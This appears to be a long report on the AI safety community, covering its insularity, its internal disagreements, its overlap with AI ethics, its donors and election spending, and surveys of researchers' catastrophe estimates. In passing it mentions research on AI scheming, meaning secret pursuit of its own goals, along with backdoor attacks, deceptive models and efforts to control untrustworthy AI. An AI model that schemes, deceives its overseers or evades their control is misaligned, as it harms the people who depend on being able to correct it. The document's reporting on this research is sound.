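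Ahmed's team found that people came to AI safety from a few disciplines, mainly computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. This could easily affect the research. A mathematician who hears that a system might harm people is likely to look for a flaw in the system's objective, while a sociologist might ask who bought it and who can complain. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts about research on human subjects, reports that scholars criticised the safety field for leaving out people outside its in-group and for neglecting complex effects on society. It adds that the field has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems.

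The lawyer Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thinks the community is already too varied to dismiss as insular. He points to its members around the world, who include law professors, computer scientists, and people who build AI and would lose money if governments restricted it. But he also counts people who raised similar doubts without ever calling themselves members, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Counting everyone who shares a worry will make a community look diverse even if its core is insular. An international membership also does little to answer the criticism if members in different countries have all read the same few books.

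### The charge of insularity

One critic, David Krueger, is an AI professor in Montreal who works on AI risks himself. In 2023 he wrote on LessWrong about why safety researchers outside universities did not publish at the usual machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, they gave him three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

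Working outside mainstream conferences can lead researchers to duplicate existing work. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do, became very popular with safety trainees. Researchers in natural language processing complained that the trainees ignored mainstream conferences and so kept reinventing existing methods. Reviewers from that field could have caught the repetition.

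A more serious problem is that shared assumptions may bias the results. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that researchers who expect rogue behaviour may read too much into what a model does, as ape-language researchers did fifty years ago when they let their hopes guide their interpretation. Most of the papers reporting scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors. The critics still took scheming seriously, which is why they wanted stricter experiments.

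Personal ties make independence harder to judge. METR tests the most advanced AI models, and its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies that build them. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts in good faith, but outsiders have no way to check this. Strangers also have a harder time getting in. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that when he was choosing members for a new team, it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person".

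Safety researchers usually reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Conference review in computer science has also deteriorated, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds now rely on preprints, not only those working on safety. Safety researchers also get quick, detailed criticism on their forums, which journals rarely provide.

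Speed is a good reason to post first and seek review afterwards. It does not excuse failing to seek outside criticism, and only one of the three reasons that Krueger heard concerned time. The habit may be weakening. *Apply to MATS 9.0* credited the programme's researchers with more than 115 papers and 5,200 citations, and MATS now counts more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations. Those totals include preprints and count citations from friends and strangers equally. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, maps who publishes with whom and finds that people with both academic and company credentials connect academia and industry.

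Critics of the community also review one another's work. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue that published Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that its contributors had commented on each other's papers, several of which had been hard to get published. This is normal in a small field, and it suggests that the problem with AI safety is less how close its researchers are than how much now depends on them. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, makes this point about AI companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the companies wrote internally without consulting the communities that their products affect.

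*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). These requirements would not slow them down much, and outsiders could check a claim without knowing or trusting the person who made it. This would help with faulty experiments but do less about the choice of questions, because a group can document its work perfectly and still study only the dangers that interest it.

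### Disagreement inside the field

Senior members of the AI safety community disagree in private about the risks of AI, which suggests that the community does not simply enforce agreement. Euan McLean interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in May 2024. Seven broadly accepted the story that a misaligned system takes over, and two rejected it. Some were more worried about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Krueger thought the underlying problem was that countries are bad at acting together, as they have been on climate change.

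They also disagreed about the technology. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, with improvements, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the four, recalled that people had once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. He suspected they were making the same mistake with language models. Four thought progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. The counts do not add up to 17 because McLean did not discuss every topic with everyone.

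When he asked what the community had done wrong, among the most common answers were insularity, too much theory and too little independent thought. Other complaints conflicted. Some interviewees thought the community had fuelled a race by supporting the leading AI companies, while others thought its calls for a pause had been unhelpful. Several criticised MIRI's theoretical approach. Evan Hubinger defended it by saying that researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. That is only a partial excuse, because from about 2017 they could have looked for weaknesses in strong Go programs.

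McLean chose people partly for their range of opinions, so the interviews probably exaggerate how divided the field was. Nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism. More importantly, everyone he approached already took the idea of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. They had real disagreements about how it might happen and what to do about it, but the interviews did not include outsiders who doubted the whole idea.

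*From Paperclips to Bombs* used a text classifier to measure how often people on the community's forums wrote about different kinds of risk. They turned towards more tangible dangers after the release of ChatGPT, and did so again, to a smaller extent, after GPT-4. The community did not split into camps, since most people wrote about the whole range of risks. Its members evidently change the subject when the technology changes, and they tend to do so together, as one would expect whether they were responding to the same evidence or to each other.

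### What safety and ethics researchers share

AI ethics researchers, who have studied harm from real systems for years, are probably the outsiders with the most to offer the safety community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the two fields in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, using 3,550 papers available by July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from that field's two largest conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and collected 1,397 more, mostly from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers.

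Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the words in the papers' titles and abstracts, and one of them then sorted every paper by the risks it addressed. Ethics papers were far more likely to mention injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition, while safety papers were far more likely to mention catastrophe and backdoor attacks, which plant hidden weaknesses in a model. The two researchers also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, usually for different reasons.

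| Shared concern | What ethics papers tend to ask | What safety papers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can explain | Can a person understand a decision and act on the explanation? | Can engineers understand, monitor and control the model? |
| Badly specified systems | Do people and the system misunderstand each other in use? | Did the designers get the requirements wrong? |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Do the tests measure fairness properly? | Do the tests detect weak or dangerous capabilities? |
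| Weak governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong? | Does the system stay reliable throughout its life? |
| Undisclosed training data | Whose work is in it, and is any of it abusive or illegal? | What has the model memorised, and what can it do as a result? |
| Conditions that change after training | Does the system stay fair? | Does the system still work? |
| Malicious use | Will the system obey unethical commands? | Can an attacker get round its safeguards? |

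A bank explaining a refused loan and a laboratory trying to catch a deceptive model both need to know why a system produced its output. They may need different methods, because a customer needs a reason she can challenge, while an engineer needs a signal to monitor. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that researchers work together on such problems without first settling their differences over values. They think this would achieve more than trying to discredit the other side, ignoring it, or talking past it at a shared conference.

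Abstracts in AI safety and AI ethics have become more alike, mainly because safety abstracts have come to resemble ethics abstracts. This fits the view that the safety field has broadened, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. Their sample excludes blog posts, which lack the necessary publication data, so it misses much of the forum writing that critics consider most insular.

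Researchers who write similar abstracts do not necessarily work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed the network around more than 6,000 papers and found that most links were within AI safety or within AI ethics, with only fragile connections between the two fields.

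## Who pays for work on AI risk?

The AI safety community's fellowships, prizes and research groups depend mostly on a few donors who made their fortunes in technology. Their giving was modest for years and is now growing very fast. Much of the new money comes from shares in AI companies, including some that the recipients are supposed to monitor.

### The donors

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

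Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). The funder's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes statistics on AI progress.

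Coefficient Giving says it is moving fast because it thinks AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the member of staff who investigated it, so fewer people have a chance to object. Coefficient took 12 days, which is quick for any foundation, to go from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman to approving an initial $10 million for his institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety.

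The other donors give much less. The table combines Coefficient's own figures with those in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum whose numbers are often best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Rich donors whom it advises |
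| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Smaller funds | About $30 million | About $50 million | Various |
| Total | About $500 million | About $1.8 billion | |

Some of these forecasts are shaky. The figure for Longview simply doubles what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants when the bulletin appeared, and its programme on "AI resilience" covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. Some money may also be counted twice, because one fund can give to another.

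Jaan Tallinn, a Skype programmer who invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made 89 grants in 2025. His priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, and off-switches. None of these would obviously raise an AI company's share price.

The bulletin does not list the Future of Life Institute, which both makes grants and campaigns for regulation. Its biggest gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. The institute could not have sold so many tokens at that price, so it had less than that to spend.

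Cryptocurrency also produced the field's worst funding crisis. By September 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had promised about $160 million to causes including AI safety. When FTX collapsed two months later, some recipients lost money they had planned to spend. Effective Ventures, the charity that then included 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million to the bankrupt company. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years for fraud. His companies had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. The administrators sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors.

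Governments pay for some of the work directly. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the largest employer in the field, with about 75 people working on safety research and policy in 2025. It also funds outside research. Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, a newsletter from 2025, reported that the institute had opened a £15 million fund for alignment research, with grants of up to £1 million. AI companies also employ safety researchers but rarely publish what they spend on them, so the total in the table excludes that spending.

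### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about 60 times what the donors in the table expect to give this year. If a tenth of it went to AI safety over ten years, it would roughly match Coefficient's present spending.

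The company and its employees have also made promises. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises a three-part estimate by the news site TechCrunch. A new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 5 per cent of the company, worth about $80 billion. Employees may have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and Anthropic may add $53 billion, because it gives three shares for every one from longer-serving staff and matches newer staff one for one. The estimate does not mention the founders' pledge, and adding that pledge to the total might count some shares twice.

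Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, which is closer to the concerns of AI ethics researchers. At least one founder plans to give to the Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children. Charities that work on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare are also preparing for the money. But TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the employees' money would go to groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety.

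The money may also arrive slowly, or not at all. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the shares may lose value before then. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors. Some of the founders have been interested in giving for a long time. Jared Kaplan remembers discussing the most effective charities with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students.

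### How large is the field?

In September 2025, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff. About 600 did technical research, and about 500 worked on policy, governance and campaigning. In 2022 the total was about 400.

These figures come from a list of 115 organisations, with staff numbers estimated largely from their websites. The list includes Apart Research twice. It counts 10 people at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, where a member puts the number at about 18, and 25 at a Cambridge centre where perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant. It omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation. The true number is probably higher, but the count is good enough to show that the whole field had fewer people than many individual universities.

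Funding is now growing faster than staff numbers. The donors' total should more than triple in one year, while staff numbers took three years to grow nearly as much. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is staff time and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

The sums are still tiny beside what the industry spends. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived things such as data centres and chips. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion. That is about 400 times the donors' $1.8 billion.

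Venture funding is also much larger than donations. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one private round before it went public (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). That is 36 times the donors' expected total for the year. Adding it to the capital spending would count part of the money twice, because Anthropic rents computers from some of the same four companies.

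The ratio of 400 to 1 is rough, because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and the donors' total excludes governments and the companies' own safety teams. But even if the missing safety money were three times as large as everything in the table, the ratio would still be about 100 to 1. Philanthropists worried about AI are therefore not paying for the AI boom. The ratio doesn't mean that safety research should get hundreds of times more money, since researchers need salaries and some computing but no power stations. The philanthropists' money matters more where a few million dollars can have a large effect, such as in think tanks, in congressional offices and on YouTube.

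### Conflicts of interest

A donor who owns part of an AI company gets richer when the company does well. Even if everyone involved is honest, the donor may then prefer safety work that suits the company, or rules that hurt its rivals more than the company itself, and people who depend on the donor's grants may hesitate to criticise the company.

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and the main source of Coefficient's money. He and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesperson did not name the non-profit. The move answers the charge of greed, but if the non-profit funds AI safety, its grants will still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

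Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a clearer case. Its stake may grow by another two percentage points each time the company's valuation rises by more than half compared with the offer price, starting at about $124.50 a share. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, concludes from the company's prospectus that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and many safety researchers consider it the most dangerous step. A group that wanted to stop this process could be asking the fund for money whose value depends on the process going ahead.

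Funders can also have personal ties to the people they fund. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was frank, but readers could not tell from it whether Open Philanthropy would have funded a lab without these ties.

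Such ties will matter more now that Anthropic's staff are becoming donors. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that the company employs many new millionaires and billionaires who are effective altruists, or at least curious about the movement. Shultz dislikes the movement, but even a sympathiser could have a practical worry about these donors. People who once needed Coefficient's approval may soon have a second source of money. That would be healthy, but the new donors often belong to the same social circle.

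A dominant donor can also shape a field by what it declines to fund. One reply in *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread started by Luke Muehlhauser (formerly of MIRI, now at Coefficient), says that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation seems to have very little interest in funding right-of-centre organisations. If so, the groups that argue for AI safety in Washington will lean left regardless of the evidence about AI, and conservative politicians will have more reason to distrust them.

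Open Philanthropy also helped to fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Congress has few staff who understand AI, and similar fellowships have long placed scientists there. Critics object that a fellow whose salary comes from a donor with firm views on AI legislation may help to write that legislation. Defenders reply that the donor does not direct the fellows' work. But the donor would have little need to direct it if the selection process favoured people who already share its concerns.

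Funding therefore explains much about which opinions have organizations, staff and spokespeople behind them, but it does not show whether those opinions are right. Millions of dollars from Coefficient will let Redwood run more experiments on AI systems that might deceive their users, and somebody still has to check whether the experiments are sound. A conflict of interest is a reason to check more carefully. Anyone who rejects a view because of one would also have to reject the views of those who oppose regulation, whose donors have much more to lose from strict rules.

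### Paying for attention

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and created a pipeline of people into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. However, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships.

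Campaigners have since turned to video. The advocacy group ControlAI pays YouTubers to cover the risk of catastrophe. Other organisations train their own presenters. Mox, for example, has advertised a paid, full-time, three-month fellowship for twenty people making videos about AI safety. It calls this "attention arbitrage" and calculates that a dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing.

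If the figure is right, this attention is very cheap, but the figure measures viewing time rather than persuasion or the accuracy of the videos, and it comes from an organisation promoting its own programme. Viewers tend to trust a YouTuber because they think they are hearing the presenter's own opinion. They may be, since a sponsor can pay somebody who sincerely agrees with it, but the money still affects how many such videos get made and how often a viewer meets the same argument.

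Manifund's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* describes an alternative to paying creators for videos. The French safety centre CeSIA proposed to give established creators free advice on their scripts and put them in touch with experts, perhaps including Bengio or Russell. But creators would still hear mainly from experts an AI safety group had chosen.

Defenders of the industry also advertise. Build American AI, a group linked to the industry's main political fund, spent over $5 million on advertisements about data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas in the autumn of 2026. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) describes one advertisement that praised the electricians and engineers who build the centres and said that politicians and "special interests" would not build the future.

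### Money in elections

Both sides also spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025. Truthdig reported that it had received $125.79 million by late October 2026. More than 99 per cent of that came from five gifts. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, their firm gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

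Public First, which supports stricter rules, was formed a few months later to oppose it. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Such a condition keeps the company's own money out of campaigns, but it may let the non-profit spend more of its other money on them.

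Public First, which supports regulation, spent more than $63 million by its own count, while its opponent Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but Leading the Future's win rate was inflated by the many candidates it supported in safe seats. For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

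The hardest-fought race was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI regulation law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. Winning still cost Leading the Future money, because OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Bores told reporters that the spending had made AI a bigger issue.

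Afterwards the super PACs became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Their spending also became harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

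A third group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against a California Democrat and a Montana Republican, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The two committees, both friendly to the industry, had supported Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, normally a safe state for her party.

Even winning candidates did not always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. By election day, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and politicians notice public opinion. But opponents of regulation can succeed with far fewer allies than its supporters need, because a federal law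 has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then escape a veto.

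## What do AI researchers think of the warnings and of those who give them?

Most AI researchers do not work for the organisations that these donors support, but many of them still think advanced AI could end in catastrophe. About half of those who answered the latest large survey put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Researchers worry more about disinformation, though, and disagree about whether AI development should slow down. Some of the field's best-known scientists dismiss the warnings, and others who once dismissed them now give them.

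### The AI Impacts surveys

The figures that newspapers and campaigners quote usually come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The fourth took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest of its kind at the time, which must be a mistake, because the project's 2023 survey was much larger.

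| Survey | Answers analysed | Median chance of extinction or something similarly bad | Even odds that machines beat people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | by 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | by 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | by 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | by 2042 |

The 2016 median comes from a question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, with human extinction as the example. Later rounds asked about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that Zhang and colleagues got a lower median, 2 per cent, from a similar question. Their autumn 2019 survey had 524 respondents in all. About two-thirds of them wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, so a researcher can evidently think the worst outcome very unlikely and still want more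 work on preventing it.

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. It got 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Their mean answer to the extinction question was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up, so the median better represents the typical respondent. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

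Opinion probably did not change sharply, although the median doubled in fourteen months. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5 per cent until enough people have moved and then jumps to 10. The mean, which moves more smoothly, rose by only about two points from the 16.2 per cent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023.

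Few respondents expect only disaster or only success. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, reported that 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, as did 59 per cent of the pessimists for extremely good outcomes.

In the 2024 round, 72 per cent of respondents wanted AI safety research to have more or much more priority, compared with 49 per cent in 2016. AI Impacts defines such research broadly, as work that aims to minimise the risks of AI systems, so somebody who audits hiring software for bias could agree as readily as somebody who fears an AI takeover. Respondents were much more divided about speed. 34 per cent said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, while 29 per cent chose the current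 pace and 34 per cent a slower one.

Campaigners sometimes simplify the main result. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher saw about a 10 per cent chance "that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Grace sees some evidence that extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability, because several respondents wrote in other disasters.

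### How far the numbers can be trusted

Nine out of ten people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the published figures are too high. Grace answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 round, when 15 per cent replied. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. She concedes that members of the AI safety community are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the community cannot have supplied many of the answers. People who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else.

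This deals well with the suspicion that activists swamped the survey, but it cannot exclude a milder bias, because nobody knows what the people who did not reply think. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the 51 per cent who gave such answers in 2024 would represent about 34 per cent of the people invited. That would be much less striking, but it would still mean that about a third of the people publishing at the main conferences saw a serious chance of catastrophe.

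Other critics distrust the organiser. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the 2023 round's ties to effective altruism and to the way it framed its questions. Grace replies that in 2022 she sent invitations under several names and logos, including MIRI's, and response rates hardly differed, though she admits this was not a careful experiment. She also says that such surveys are easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias.

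A critic could reply that the money is easy to find because the field's donors are interested in the question. The organiser's outlook probably affects the choice of questions more than the answers. A survey by people who study welfare systems might have asked thousands of researchers how likely AI was to cut eligible families off their benefits, and the headlines would have been about that.

The wording of the extinction question has a larger effect than either of these problems. AI Impacts assigns different versions to people at random. In 2023, the median answer was 5 per cent among those asked about catastrophe from any AI advances, and 10 per cent among those asked only about catastrophe from people losing control of AI. The second kind of catastrophe is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely. Presumably the more specific version made the danger easier to imagine.

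In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, respondents who saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave estimates of the risk of extinction that were nearly a million times lower. Grace points out that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means one in a million would be more likely to type 0 or 1 than 5. She is probably right, but answers that change this much with the format are at best a rough guide.

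Questions about timing have produced another contradiction. In 2024 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave even odds by 2042. It asked others when every occupation could be fully automated, and their answers gave even odds by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large but thinks that different definitions and framings may partly explain it. The gap has shrunk from about a century in 2022 and 69 years in 2023, but 2042 alone is still an incomplete summary of the researchers' forecasts.

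AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people at frontier laboratories, the companies building the most advanced models, because they publish less and less at the venues it uses. Including more of them would probably have made the predicted dates earlier. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025 with leading researchers from frontier laboratories and universities. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that AI could set off explosive growth. Even so, 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

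Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She defends asking for them because people often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The surveys show that this assumption was false, even allowing for the problems above.

### What worries researchers most

Researchers who consider a catastrophe possible do not necessarily worry much about it. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts also asked how concerned researchers were about a list of things that might happen in the next thirty years. Among respondents, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, for example through deepfakes, and 77 per cent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 per cent had that level of concern about a powerful AI system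 with badly set goals. As a commenter on the forum thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued about the previous round, non-response distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts the headline probabilities.

Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported on an even larger survey, which found still less concern about extinction. Researchers at University College London questioned 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked to give their main concern in their own words. The response rate was 4 per cent, so the bias from non-response could be worse than in Grace's surveys. The two results are compatible, because researchers can believe that AI might cause extinction and still name something else as their main concern.

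Specialists in AI risk do not agree on a main danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the experts, and the centralisation of power came second, with 23.5 per cent. Random picks would have given each risk about 12.5 per cent, so even the top two were not far ahead.

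The same experts put the chance that AI causes "catastrophic harm" within five years at 10 per cent without more safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* They counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. A bad enough cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anybody, so this figure is not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 10 per cent.

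Two small surveys from autumn 2026 followed a series of public warnings by current and former employees of AI companies. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. As the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose misuse by people, 28.2 per cent chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4 per cent chose misaligned AI. Almost two-thirds thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and only a tenth expected it to be extremely bad.

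Of the Cybernews respondents, 39.2 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause. Together they form a majority for going slower, which AI Impacts did not find in 2024. Opinion may have shifted, but the Cybernews sample was not random, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten points. The questions also differed. In a 2025 survey of 475 people, mostly academics, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 70 per cent opposed halting research on AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing*. Many people who oppose a halt could still accept a slower pace.

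In November, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers. Some thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, while others thought nobody knew enough to give a number. The highest estimates, between 60 and 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg. The three colleagues probably did not reach such unusual views independently. They may have convinced one another with good arguments, but in that case their answers should count for less than three separate opinions.

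### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and their familiarity with eight technical terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

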